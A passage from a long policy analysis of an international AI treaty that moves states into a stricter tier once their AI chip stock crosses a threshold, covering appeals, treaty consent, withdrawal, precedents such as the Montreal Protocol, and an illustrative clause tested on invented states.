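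MetLife also lost an argument about its foreign assets, partly because it had not raised the argument with FSOC. A similar rule applied when ByteDance tried to introduce new evidence in court. The rule stops a company from delaying a decision by holding back its best evidence, but it can be harsh on an objector who doesn't know which evidence will matter. The body should therefore send State M its draft finding and allow about 30 days for a reply. After that, it should admit only evidence that State M could not have produced earlier.

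### When the objector is a state

A company can give its records to a judge to contest a classification, but a state may be unable to disprove a chip count without revealing a military data centre. The treaty body may also have relied on intelligence from the state's rival that it can't show to the state.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has a partial solution, although it covers evaluations of AI models and fines under the AI Act rather than disputes over classification. A developer receives redacted copies of the documents cited against it. A few named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full file, but they can't pass the secrets on to the developer. In a treaty dispute, experts from countries acceptable to both sides could examine the evidence in the same way. A classification should never depend on evidence that nobody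 acting for the objecting state has seen. This rule would make some intelligence unusable, but without it a rival could push State M into Tier 3 with an accusation that State M had no chance to answer.

The reasons for a ruling should be as public as possible. Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reports that the court kept even Collyer's opinion sealed for about a week.

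States can also retaliate. If State M loses, it could expel inspectors or leave the treaty, and a powerful state could threaten the home countries of panel members. Appointing members for a single long, non-renewable term would reduce the pressure on them but not on their governments.

Rivals may also want to bring cases. The court held that Opera had standing to challenge Edge's exemption. A treaty should let any party challenge a decision to release a state or leave it in a lower tier, because the state that benefits will not challenge it. But a rival could use repeated challenges to keep State M in Tier 3, so each party should be limited to one challenge per decision and a short deadline.

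No court has automatic authority over states. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented, so parties to an AI treaty would have to accept a tribunal when they join. Even then, a state might ignore the ruling, as China did after losing the South China Sea arbitration in 2016. A state can also stop a tribunal from working by blocking appointments, as the United States did with the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which lost its quorum in 2019. The parties should therefore appoint substitute members in advance.

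A technical panel could recount chips or rerun a model's tests within weeks, and its members would understand the evidence. They would be less suited to deciding what "on its territory" means for a cluster in orbit. Arbitrators, usually one chosen by each side and a neutral chair, could settle such questions, but they would take longer and would depend on experts for the facts. A political council could consider a war or another emergency that the formula ignores, but it would also bring back the problem that automatic graduation was meant to solve, particularly if the objecting state or its allies had a veto.

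The council should have no role in individual cases. The panel could handle objections about data and inference, and arbitrators could handle objections about the rule:

| | The figure is wrong | The figure is right but misleading | The body misapplied the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | certifying body, if the state gave full access; otherwise the state | the state | certifying body must justify its reading |
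| Standard of proof | more likely than not | 75% probability | correct reading of the treaty |
| Time limit for objecting | 30 days | 30 days; later only on new facts, at most every six months | 30 days |
| Who decides | technical panel | technical panel | arbitrators |
| Deadline for a ruling | 45 days | 90 days | six months |

If State M has let inspectors in everywhere, the certifying body should have to support its own figure, because State M can't prove that it has no hidden chips. For a rebuttal, State M should have to produce the facts, because it has them.

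Rebuttals should also be narrow. State M could show that its hardware has a lasting physical limit, such as chips spread over sites that it can't connect for training. Promises about how it will use the chips should not count. A successful rebuttal could lift the restrictions on training, but inspections should continue because State M could install better links later.

### Duties during an appeal

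Courts are slow compared with the growth of AI computing power. MetLife sued within a month of its designation and waited more than 14 months for a ruling, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. The table shows how much State M's stock would grow between a classification and a ruling in each case.

| Case | Time from the decision to the ruling | Growth of State M's stock |
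|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, General Court (fast-track procedure) | 10 months | 2.2× |
| MetLife | 15 months | 3.3× |
| Opera, on Edge | 31 months | 11× |
| Meta, on Marketplace | 33 months | 13× |

Even a much faster appeal would be costly if it suspended State M's duties. In six months, the stock grows by a factor of 2^(6/9), or about 1.6. Suppose the body certifies the month 12 figure in month 14.5, State M appeals the same day and loses six months later, and the grace period is four months:

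| Rule during the appeal | Tier 3 duties begin | State M's stock by then (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| No suspension | month 18.5 | 1.7 million |
| Duties suspended, but the grace period keeps running | month 20.5 | 1.9 million |
| Duties and grace period both suspended | month 24.5 | 2.6 million |

If all its chips were connected, State M could complete about 19 training runs the size of Grok 4's during the six months of the appeal. Any government near the threshold would therefore appeal, however weak its case. The AI Act avoids this because submitting arguments does not suspend a developer's duties.

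A challenge to the data would also usually become moot before the ruling. If inspectors had counted 20,000 H100-equivalents twice, the correct total in month 12 would be 988,000, and State M would pass a million five days later. Even with a larger error, its true stock would be above a million by the ruling in month 20.5, unless the certified month-12 figure had been almost twice the correct one. The EU court judged Marketplace's designation on the facts at the time of the decision. A treaty panel should correct the old figure but keep State M in Tier 3 if a newer certified reading is above the threshold.

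The case for suspension is that some harm can't be undone. Even if State M wins its appeal, inspectors will still know what they saw, and a developer can't recover the months it lost to a pause on larger training runs. The treaty could keep the visits, notices and pause in place during an appeal but delay permanent monitoring equipment and the national licensing system. The panel should be able to lift the pause within two weeks if State M's objection looks likely to succeed.

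A forward-looking trigger makes the problem much smaller. If State M's new site counts from the start of construction, the body can certify it in month 2.5, and a six-month appeal ends in month 8.5. The site doesn't open until month 12, so State M could have its duties suspended for the whole appeal and still be ready on time, provided the grace period kept running.

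## Binding a state to heavier duties without a new ratification

Even if State M lost every appeal, it could still object that treaties bind states by consent and that it never agreed to Tier 3. Its parliament may have approved the treaty when the country had few chips, and automatic graduation would bring inspectors and training limits years later without another vote.

The main rules on consent are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States has not ratified this convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

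### Consent to a rule and to its results

Under Article 11 of the convention, a state can consent to a treaty by signature, by ratification or by "any other means if so agreed". The convention does not require new consent each time a duty starts to apply. If the treaty already contained the Tier 3 duties and the threshold when State M ratified it, State M accepted those duties conditionally, much as a borrower accepts an interest rate that follows a published index. States already do something similar under the revised small quantities protocol. State M also has some control over whether the condition is met, because it can stop adding chips.

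State M might reply that it could not foresee its own growth. The convention offers little support for this argument. Article 48 lets a state invoke an error only about a fact or situation that it assumed to exist when the parties concluded the treaty, so a bad forecast does not qualify. Article 62 lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change and the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. Parties that agree to a Tier 3 threshold plainly foresee that some states will reach it. Finke thinks Article 62 is more likely to apply if a state outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have.

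The objection has more political than legal force. State M, with 400,000 H100-equivalents, can work out that it will graduate in about a year. A state with 1,000 that grows at the same rate would take seven and a half years, and its parliament may hardly have discussed inspectors when it voted to ratify. The certifying body could formally warn such a state when it reaches 300,000, leaving it about 16 months to debate and pass laws.

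A second objection is that other states may change the threshold later. Suppose a state joins with 100,000 H100-equivalents and grows as fast as State M.

| Threshold the state ratified | When it graduates |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 million | month 30 |
| Falls to a third of its level every year, down to a floor of 100,000 | month 16 |
| Whatever a committee decides at each yearly review | possibly month 12 |

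The state can calculate the first two dates before it ratifies, so its consent covers them. In the third case, the state has consented only to a procedure and to whoever controls it. A published floor and a limit on each year's cut would give the committee limited discretion.

The meaning of a duty may also change after a parliament approves it. "On-site inspection" could mean a few visits a year when State M ratifies and permanent cameras by the time it graduates. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpretation takes account of the parties' later agreements and practice, so the meaning can shift without a new vote. The convention does protect states against new duties, because under Article 40 an amendment to a multilateral treaty binds only the parties that join it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Most of the difficult drafting choices concern that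 exception.

### The Montreal Protocol's 0.3-kilogram test

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, comes closest to moving states between classes by a numerical threshold. Under its Article 5, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per head each year could delay its cuts by ten years. The original wording, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), allowed a country to qualify at any time in the protocol's first ten years. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, and the current wording, in UNEP's *Article 5*, gives the cut-off as 1 January 1999.

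Every party had ratified the full schedule of cuts, so a country that went over the limit didn't have to accept any new duty. It only lost the delay in making those cuts.

The per-head limit favoured large countries. One with a billion people could consume 300,000 tonnes a year and keep the delay, while one with 2 million people would lose it at 600 tonnes. The countries that exceeded the limit were mostly small and wealthy. In the early 1990s the parties classified several developing countries, including Kuwait, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, as outside Article 5 because they had reported too much consumption. These countries then had to follow the industrialised countries' schedule and contribute to the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply. They returned to Article 5 after reporting lower figures. By the end of 2025 the fund had approved about $16.1 million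 for Kuwait, according to UNEP.

States therefore moved between classes because of a number, in both directions and without a new ratification. The process wasn't quite automatic, since the parties recorded the changes in decisions at their yearly meetings, and they relied on figures that the states reported. State M's treaty would need a way to check the figures and to reclassify states without a meeting.

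After the cut-off date at the end of 1998, no country could qualify by reducing its consumption. Article 5 also forbids countries in the group to exceed 0.3 kilograms. A country that later exceeded this limit would have been in breach, but nothing in the article moves it to the other class. The phase-out soon brought consumption of the original chemicals close to zero everywhere, so the test no longer distinguished between countries.

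The class of countries with lighter duties has lasted longer than the test for belonging to it. UNEP counted 135 Article 5 countries among the 185 parties that had reported data for 2024, and they still include Singapore and South Korea. In 2016, the parties added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, and gave Article 5 countries later schedules that start with a freeze in 2024 or 2028. They chose the 2028 group by name, and it includes Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are among the world's richest countries. A few countries, such as Slovenia and Romania, have left Article 5, but at their own request.

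An AI treaty should therefore test states for as long as it is in force. Its drafters should also be wary of another part of Article 5. A developing country can notify the other parties that it can't meet its duties because it hasn't received enough money or technology, and the non-compliance procedure then stops until the parties next meet. This is fair to a poor state setting up its first chip register in Tier 2, but it would suspend the procedure against State M for up to a year, which is far too long at State M's rate of growth.

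### Changing the terms after ratification

Thresholds, technical definitions and lists of states will all need changes during the life of a treaty. The ship-safety convention SOLAS (the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea) now treats silence as agreement for most technical amendments. Under its 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had accepted it, and none of the six sets adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect. Under the 1974 version, a technical amendment usually takes effect unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. A state that objects in time doesn't have to follow the amendment, even if it takes effect for everyone else.

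The right to object does little harm in shipping, because few shipowners want vessels that foreign ports might turn away. It would defeat a graduation rule, though, because State M would be the first to object. Tacit acceptance suits routine updates, such as adding new chips to the table of H100-equivalents. Even there, the treaty should let a large enough group of objectors block a change but should not let a single state exempt itself, because exemptions would leave the parties counting chips differently.

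Speed is another limit. From proposal to entry into force, a SOLAS amendment normally takes at least two years.

The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure, called adjustment. Article 2(9) lets the parties change the size and timing of cuts in chemicals that the protocol already covers. Under the text reproduced by METI, Japan's economy ministry, the secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties must try to reach consensus, but can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote as a last resort. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice. The process can therefore take about a year. According to a 1993 United Nations handbook, the parties had already used it at their second and fourth meetings. In 1995 they used it to cut one percentage in the limit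 on hydrochlorofluorocarbons from 3.1 to 2.8. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state ratifies separately.

This looks like the right model for lowering a chip threshold. But the parties have always reached consensus on adjustments, so nobody knows whether a large state would obey one it had voted against.

The two-thirds rule also needs a safeguard. Article 5 countries make up 73% of the parties that reported for 2024, so they could reach two-thirds without any other party's vote. Since 1990 the protocol has therefore also required a majority within each class. In an AI treaty, the same safeguard would work badly at first. If only the United States and China were in Tier 3, a majority of that tier would require both, so each would have a veto. With State M as a third member, any two could form a majority.

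#### Who could change the thresholds in two draft treaties

Scher and colleagues openly accept such vetoes. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, closely resembles their draft. In both drafts, an emergency change to a threshold lapses after thirty days unless the council confirms it, but the two councils are very different.

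| | Scher draft | Book draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | United States and China at first | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Making a threshold change last | both must agree | a majority of members present and voting |
| Amending the treaty itself | the council, by consensus | all parties, or no rejection within 90 days if the council recommends the change |
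| State M's influence, if it isn't on the council | can make recommendations, which the council may ignore | can block an amendment but not a threshold change |

Ten members make a quorum in the book draft, so as few as six states could lower a threshold for the whole world, possibly against the votes of both the United States and China. In the Scher draft, two states could rewrite every other party's duties. A state that ratifies either text has legally consented to this, since the Vienna Convention lets a treaty set its own amendment procedure. But State M's parliament would be approving whatever Washington and Beijing later agreed on, which is much harder to defend at home than a number in an annex. Scher and colleagues chose a small council because fewer vetoes make decisions faster. They see the need for consensus as protection against pressure to loosen the rules, but the same vetoes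 would also stop the council from tightening them.

#### Lists of named states

The 1992 UN climate convention gives each state the most control. Its Annex I lists the industrialised countries that have the heavier duties, and the parties can add a country only with its approval. Malta and Cyprus joined at their own request. South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf states never joined, though they grew rich, and China became the world's largest emitter without a binding target under the Kyoto Protocol, which relied on nearly the same list. It is hard for a country to get off the list. Turkey spent years asking to be removed from both Annex I and the list of countries that must provide finance, but in 2001 the other parties removed it only from the finance list.

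Such a list binds a state only with its consent. But a state that has to approve its own graduation will usually decline, so the list is useful mainly for naming the first members of Tier 3 when the treaty takes effect.

### When domestic law doesn't follow

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state can't use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. Article 46 makes a narrow exception if the state's consent violated a fundamental rule of its own law about who may conclude treaties, and the violation was obvious to any other state acting in good faith. State M could therefore owe the other parties a duty to admit inspectors even while its own courts bar them from entering.

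*NRDC v. EPA*, a 2006 case in the federal appeals court in Washington, shows how this can happen. The Montreal Protocol banned the production of methyl bromide, a pesticide, in industrialised countries from 2005, except for critical uses that the parties agreed on. At a meeting in 2004, the parties set the American allowance and decided that countries should take account of existing stocks before permitting new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), arguing that the agency's rule allowed more new production than the parties' decisions did.

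The court ruled that American judges could not enforce these decisions as law. The Senate had approved the protocol and Congress had passed a statute to carry it out, but neither had voted on what the parties decided in 2004. If such decisions automatically became American law, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, which the judges thought would raise serious constitutional problems. They treated the decisions as political commitments for governments to enforce through negotiation.

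This is a warning for automatic graduation but probably doesn't rule it out. The disputed decisions were not adjustments under Article 2(9). Congress had accepted adjustments in advance, because the US Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include them. Congress could do the same for AI by writing the Tier 3 duties into a statute now and making them apply once the United States passes the threshold. American courts have long accepted laws that depend on a later finding of fact. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that took effect when the president found that another country was treating American goods unfairly.

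The remaining difficulty is that the certifying body is not an American official. The statute could require the president to confirm the body's finding within 30 days, which would satisfy more judges but create another chance for delay. The duties should therefore start after the 30 days unless the president has filed an objection with the treaty's technical panel. Some courts might still see this automatic start as delegating power to foreigners.

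German law offers more room. Under Article 59(2) of Germany's constitution, parliament must approve important treaties by statute. In 1999 the government agreed to a new NATO strategy that included crisis operations beyond the defence of the members' territory, and did not ask parliament to approve it. A parliamentary group sued. In 2001 the Federal Constitutional Court sided with the government, because the strategy developed the existing treaty without amending it. But the court held that parliament's original approval would not cover a change that went beyond the treaty's basic programme.

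Lowering a threshold within a published range should pass that test, because parliament saw the range when it voted. A new ban on AI research probably would not.

Some states' constitutions may require a new vote whatever the treaty provides. For those states, the parties could put the Tier 3 duties in a separate protocol, which each state would sign when it joined the main treaty and apply provisionally once it passed the threshold. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this, but unless the parties agree otherwise, a state can stop applying the protocol by announcing that it does not intend to ratify. Passing the domestic law beforehand is therefore much safer.

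### Leaving the treaty to avoid graduation

A state that can't block its graduation may still withdraw. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, it normally has to leave the whole treaty, so State M couldn't reject Tier 3 and keep the benefits of Tier 2. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only where the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least 12 months' notice.

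Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and started building a data centre, members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country, and the fastest such data centre so far took about four months to build. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements. If no outside country had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

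That reasoning deals with protecting members against a state outside the treaty, but omits the case of a member that wants to withdraw. Suppose the certifying body confirms State M's stock in month 14.5 and the Tier 3 duties bind in month 18.5. The table shows how late State M could give notice of withdrawal and still avoid all the Tier 3 duties.

| Notice period | Where it appears | Latest notice that avoids Tier 3 |
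|---|---|---|
| 3 months | New START, Biological Weapons Convention | month 15.5 |
| 4 months | Finke's recommendation | month 14.5 |
| 6 months | START | month 12.5 |
| 12 months | Scher draft, Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | month 6.5 |
| 24 months | Washington Naval Treaty | more than 5 months before the example begins |

If withdrawal required four months' notice, State M could wait for the official finding, give notice the same day and leave just as its duties began. A twelve-month notice period is better, but State M knows its own building plans and could give notice earlier.

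A treaty with a long notice period therefore also needs a rule that graduation continues while a state is leaving. If State M's forecasts show that it will pass the threshold before its exit date, the Tier 3 duties should begin as soon as it gives notice. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state that is fighting a war when its notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. An AI treaty could follow this precedent and delay an exit until the state has finished or stopped any large training run and inspectors have closed their open cases.

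Under the default rule in Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it, but remains responsible for obligations that arose while it was a member. State M would still have to pay its unpaid contributions and answer for past violations, but it could send the inspectors home. The parties can agree otherwise, so any duty meant to survive withdrawal has to be in the text that State M ratifies.

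Scher and colleagues' draft goes furthest. During the 12 months' notice, a departing state must hand over or permanently disable every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. State M has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents when the body first certifies a figure above the threshold. At more than $20,000 per H100, it would be giving up hardware that cost more than $24 billion. The draft also leaves a former member open to sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military attack if it works towards superintelligence.

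A government that is angry enough to leave the treaty may well refuse to give up its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, and many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea has kept its weapons programme.

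A narrower duty that survives withdrawal would be easier to accept. Inspections could continue for, say, five years at any site that State M built or equipped while it was a member, and its limits on training could last two years. Similarly, when the United States supplies nuclear material under a cooperation agreement, the recipient must keep it under safeguards even after the agreement ends.

The supply of chips is probably a stronger restraint than any of these promises. In the book draft, members normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. If State M imports its chips, its growth would stop soon after it left. The sales ban gives the treaty very little hold over China, which makes its own chips. For such states, Scher and colleagues suggest chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or switches that let the United States and China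 shut down each other's clusters. These devices would have to be in place before a state graduates, because a state already planning to leave has no reason to install them.

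## A complete rule tested on four invented states

The illustrative clause below combines one choice from each earlier step into a single rule. Its numbers come from State M's invented treaty, and real negotiators would change many of them. The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also presented as illustrative, and its writers say they are not well versed in international law.

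### An illustrative clause

1. A party's compute stock is the total capacity of the AI chips on its territory, including chips in storage. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format.
2. A party enters Tier 3 when its stock reaches 1,000,000 H100-equivalents (the entry level), or when the certifying body finds, after an examination, that a developer based there has a model scoring at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An adapted model counts only if it scores at least five points more than the model it started from.
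3. The body measures stocks every quarter and certifies them within 75 days. It uses its central estimate for a party that gives inspectors full access, and the upper bound of its 90% range for any other party. If a party sends no data, the body assumes that its stock has grown as fast as the world total.
4. A party notifies the body within two weeks once sites under construction, with power agreements, would bring its stock to the entry level. Tier 3 duties then bind on the day its working stock reaches that level, but no sooner than three months after the notice.
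5. In all other cases, Tier 3 duties bind three months after the date of the measurement.
6. A party may object within 30 days. A technical panel rules on data within 45 days and on rebuttals within 90, and arbitrators rule on the meaning of the treaty within six months. Objections do not suspend duties.
7. A party leaves Tier 3 after four consecutive quarterly figures below 90% of the entry level (the exit level), if it proves where the chips went and has developed no model that meets paragraph 2 for three years. Chips that its companies move abroad and still own or rent keep counting. Inspections continue for two more years.
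8. The parties review the entry level every year. If they can't agree, it falls to a third of its current value, but never below 100,000.
9. A party passes the laws it needs for Tier 3 by the time its stock reaches 30% of the entry level. Withdrawal takes 12 months' notice and does not stop graduation.

The unit in paragraph 1 comes from *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It, which also gives it as 15,840 units of "total processing performance", the measure used in the American rule on remote access to chips. Under that measure, a chip whose maker publishes only a 16-bit speed counts the same as it would if the maker also published an 8-bit speed twice as high. This removes most of the doubt about Huawei's Ascend 910C.

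Paragraph 5 starts the grace period on the day of the measurement, so certification happens during the grace period. State M compiles its own declaration and will already have passed its laws, so the certified figure should rarely surprise it. A state that honestly undercounted its chips would be worse off, because it would have only about two weeks between the certified figure and the new duties.

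The tests below use the first year's entry level of 1 million.

### State M under three timing designs

Suppose first that the parties review tiers every three years. State M's compute doubles four times in that period, so if it has 400,000 H100-equivalents at today's review, it will have 6.4 million at the next. The result could be even worse for a state that starts just below a million, because at the same growth rate it would have almost 16 million by the next review.

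The second design compares a 12-month average with the threshold every quarter and allows a 12-month grace period. The third uses the latest quarterly figure and a three-month grace period, as in the clause.

| Timing design | Deciding measurement | Duties bind | State M's stock by then (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every three years, no grace period | month 36 | month 36 | 6.4 million |
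| 12-month average, 12-month grace period | month 18 | month 30 | 4.0 million |
| Latest quarterly figure, three-month grace period | month 12 | month 15 | 1.3 million |
| The same, with the construction trigger | start of construction | month 12 | 1.0 million |

If the grace period started at certification instead, the third design's duties would bind in month 17.5, at 1.5 million.

These results depend on State M's growth rate. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions to the world's computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and that their growth then slowed to 2.5× a year. If State M's stock grew sixfold a year, it would be 1.5 million at the month 9 reading and 2.4 million in month 12, when the third design's duties would bind. A three-month grace period is therefore short at present growth rates, but not at sixfold growth.

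In the last row of the table, State M's growth comes from a single site of 600,000 H100-equivalents that opens in month 12. State M gives notice within two weeks of starting construction, the body certifies the plan by month 3, and the duties bind on the day the site opens. They bind three months earlier than under the third design. In three months, a million connected H100-equivalents could complete about six training runs the size of Grok 4's. State M's government also gets most of a year to prepare. Even a site built in four months, as the fastest so far was, would open about two weeks after the earliest date on which the duties could bind.

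The trigger matters more as sites grow. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that a site already under construction will have about 5.1 million in late 2028, five times the entry level.

Plans can also shrink after the body has counted them. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates is revising its 5-gigawatt project because the war with Iran changed its view of how and where to build critical infrastructure. The body should recalculate planned capacity every quarter so that a state doesn't keep preparing for a site it has given up.

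### State H hosts other countries' chips

State H has 1.2 million H100-equivalents on its territory. Foreign companies own 90% of them, and domestic companies own the other 120,000. The clause puts State H in Tier 3.

This seems right for inspections, since the chips could match Grok 4's training compute in about 12 days if they were connected. It is mostly wrong for duties to test models or limit training, because State H may have no AI developers.

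State H would object that it has to answer for companies it can't direct. The owners' home government might object too, since it may claim authority over the same sites. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, notes that the host country, the operator's home country and the users' country can all make claims over the same data centre.

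Counting by ownership would satisfy State H, but its total would fall to 120,000 H100-equivalents, and 1.2 million would lose their inspectors. A better change is to divide the Tier 3 duties. State H would handle inspections, physical security and the power to shut a site down, while the state where a developer has its headquarters would handle testing and limits on training.

That developer often does not own the chips. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power, and at the New Mexico site Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI will use. State H's tenants would therefore have to disclose their large customers to the inspectorate, a requirement cloud companies have so far resisted. Without that disclosure, a state could do much of its work on foreign chips unnoticed. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's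 AI computing power.

The division also makes the treaty more complicated. Two governments would share responsibility for each site, and each could blame the other after a violation. A developer could also move its headquarters to a country outside the treaty, so the host should take on the developer's duties whenever no other member has them. The division still seems worth the added complexity, because without it State H has a strong reason to stop at 999,000 H100-equivalents. The foreign companies could then spread 1.2 million H100-equivalents over three hosts with 400,000 each, none of them in Tier 3.

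### State W adapts a downloaded model

State W has only 5,000 H100-equivalents. One of its companies downloads a model that scores 157 and trains it further with 10²⁴ FLOP, which raises its score to 161. At 40% utilisation, the extra training takes about six days on State W's chips.

The clause has no effect on State W, whose stock is 0.5% of the entry level. The state's model is above 160, but its gain of four points is too small to count under paragraph 2.

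This is reasonable for inspections, which would find very little, but much less reasonable for the model, which scores almost as high as Claude Fable 5 did in September and which the company could publish tomorrow. The general score would also not reflect most of the change if the company had trained the model mainly for hacking.

State W's neighbours would probably complain that a dangerous model had escaped the treaty. They could ask the parties to drop the five-point rule, but without it, a small improvement to a downloaded model could put almost any state in Tier 3.

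It makes more sense to regulate how models are adapted, in every tier. Scher and colleagues would prohibit further training above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of what State W's company used. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* instead requires a licence for changes that increase a model's capability, however much compute they use. A treaty could require notice and testing for further training above 10²³ FLOP on any model that scores near the frontier, and the tests would cover dangerous abilities as well as general ones.

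Enforcement would be the main problem. About 500 H100s could perform 10²³ FLOP in six days, and satellites are unlikely to find a site that small. The body would have to rely on declarations, whistleblowers and customer checks by cloud companies. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such checks. University groups and small companies would object to the paperwork, and their objection would be partly fair, since most of their adapted models would be harmless.

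The state where the original model was developed has a better chance to act. If that state is in Tier 3, it could require its developers to test, before publishing a model's weights, how dangerous the model becomes after further training. Developers of open models would strongly oppose this, because a bad result could stop a release that their business depends on. The parties should probably adopt both changes, but expect most of the protection to come from the tests before release.

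### State N is too close to call

State N's true stock stays at exactly 1 million H100-equivalents. The body measures it with a 90% error range of 25% either way, which is realistic for a state with poor records. Even for Google, one of the better-documented owners, Epoch AI's estimate of almost 4 million H100-equivalents in TPU chips has a range from 3.1 to 4.5 million.

If State N refuses full access, the body uses the upper bound, about 1.25 million, and the state graduates at once. If State N cooperates, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each quarterly reading has a 50% chance of reaching a million. The chance that at least one of four readings does is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. Once in Tier 3, State N is unlikely to leave by mistake. A reading falls below 900,000 about a quarter of the time, but the chance of four in a row within five years is about 5%.

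The clause therefore gives the right answer for State N, but only just. It treats a slightly smaller state badly, because random measurement error can decide that state's tier. With a true stock of 850,000 and the same percentage error, the state has a 12% chance of a reading above a million each quarter, and a 41% chance of at least one within a year. After such a reading, it would wait more than three years on average for four consecutive readings under the exit level of 900,000, even though its true stock is already below that level.

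Requiring a second reading above the entry level would reduce that state's risk of graduating within the year from 41% to 4%. It would also give State N only a 50% chance of graduating that year, and its rivals would object. For State M without the construction trigger, duties would bind in month 18, at 1.6 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.3 million. The extra reading should be available only to states that give inspectors full access.

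More accurate counts would help without this delay. If inspectors reduced the error to 6% either way, a state with 850,000 would almost never appear to have a million. But they would need more visits and access to electricity records that some governments consider secret. They would also need to vary their methods so that they don't repeat the same mistake every quarter.

### Signs that the rule is failing

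A treaty body should look for patterns that ordinary growth doesn't explain. State M's stock takes about six weeks to grow from 900,000 to a million, so a state growing that fast can't report a figure in that range two quarters in a row. A state that does has slowed sharply, perhaps because it has run out of electricity or because its companies are placing new chips across the border.

States often report late, even under well-known treaties. Finke notes that new national climate plans under the Paris Agreement were due in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September. Some lateness is harmless in a chip treaty, since many members would have hardly any chips. The body should worry if the states nearest the entry level report later than the rest.

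States could begin withdrawing well before they reach the threshold. With 12 months' notice and the construction trigger, State M would have to give notice today, at 400,000 H100-equivalents, to leave before its Tier 3 duties bind in month 12. A state that takes back its notice may still leave later. North Korea took back a first notice in 1993, ten years before it announced its final withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. A state can also stop cooperating without leaving, as Russia did when it suspended its participation in New START.

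If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI* raises the related concern that a country could join a treaty, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. It therefore recommends stricter controls on chip-making equipment than on chips, which typically last only a few years. Large equipment purchases by a state approaching Tier 3 would be an early warning.

The cut-offs in this checklist are rough judgements for State M's treaty.

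| Warning sign | When to worry | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated reclassification | A state changes tier twice in two years | The error range and the gap between entry and exit levels |
| Late data | States near the entry level report later than others | Import records, and whether the default growth rate is too low |
| Stocks just under the line | Two consecutive readings between 900,000 and 1 million | Paused sites, and chips that the state's companies own or rent abroad |
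| Withdrawals before graduation | Notice from any state above 300,000 | Sites under construction and purchases of chip-making equipment |
| Conflicting trade records | One country's figure is more than twice the other's, as Juniewicz found for China and Malaysia | Re-exports and false labels |
| Strong models from small stocks | Several states below the entry level develop models that score above 160 | Whether the entry level is out of date |
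| Routine objections | Most graduating states object | The counting method, and whether objecting delays any duty |
| Missed inspections | Inspectors skip quarterly visits to states near the line | Staffing, and whether the latest cut in the entry level was too large |
| Blocked exits | States that have clearly shrunk stay in Tier 3 for years | The exit test and the accuracy of the count |
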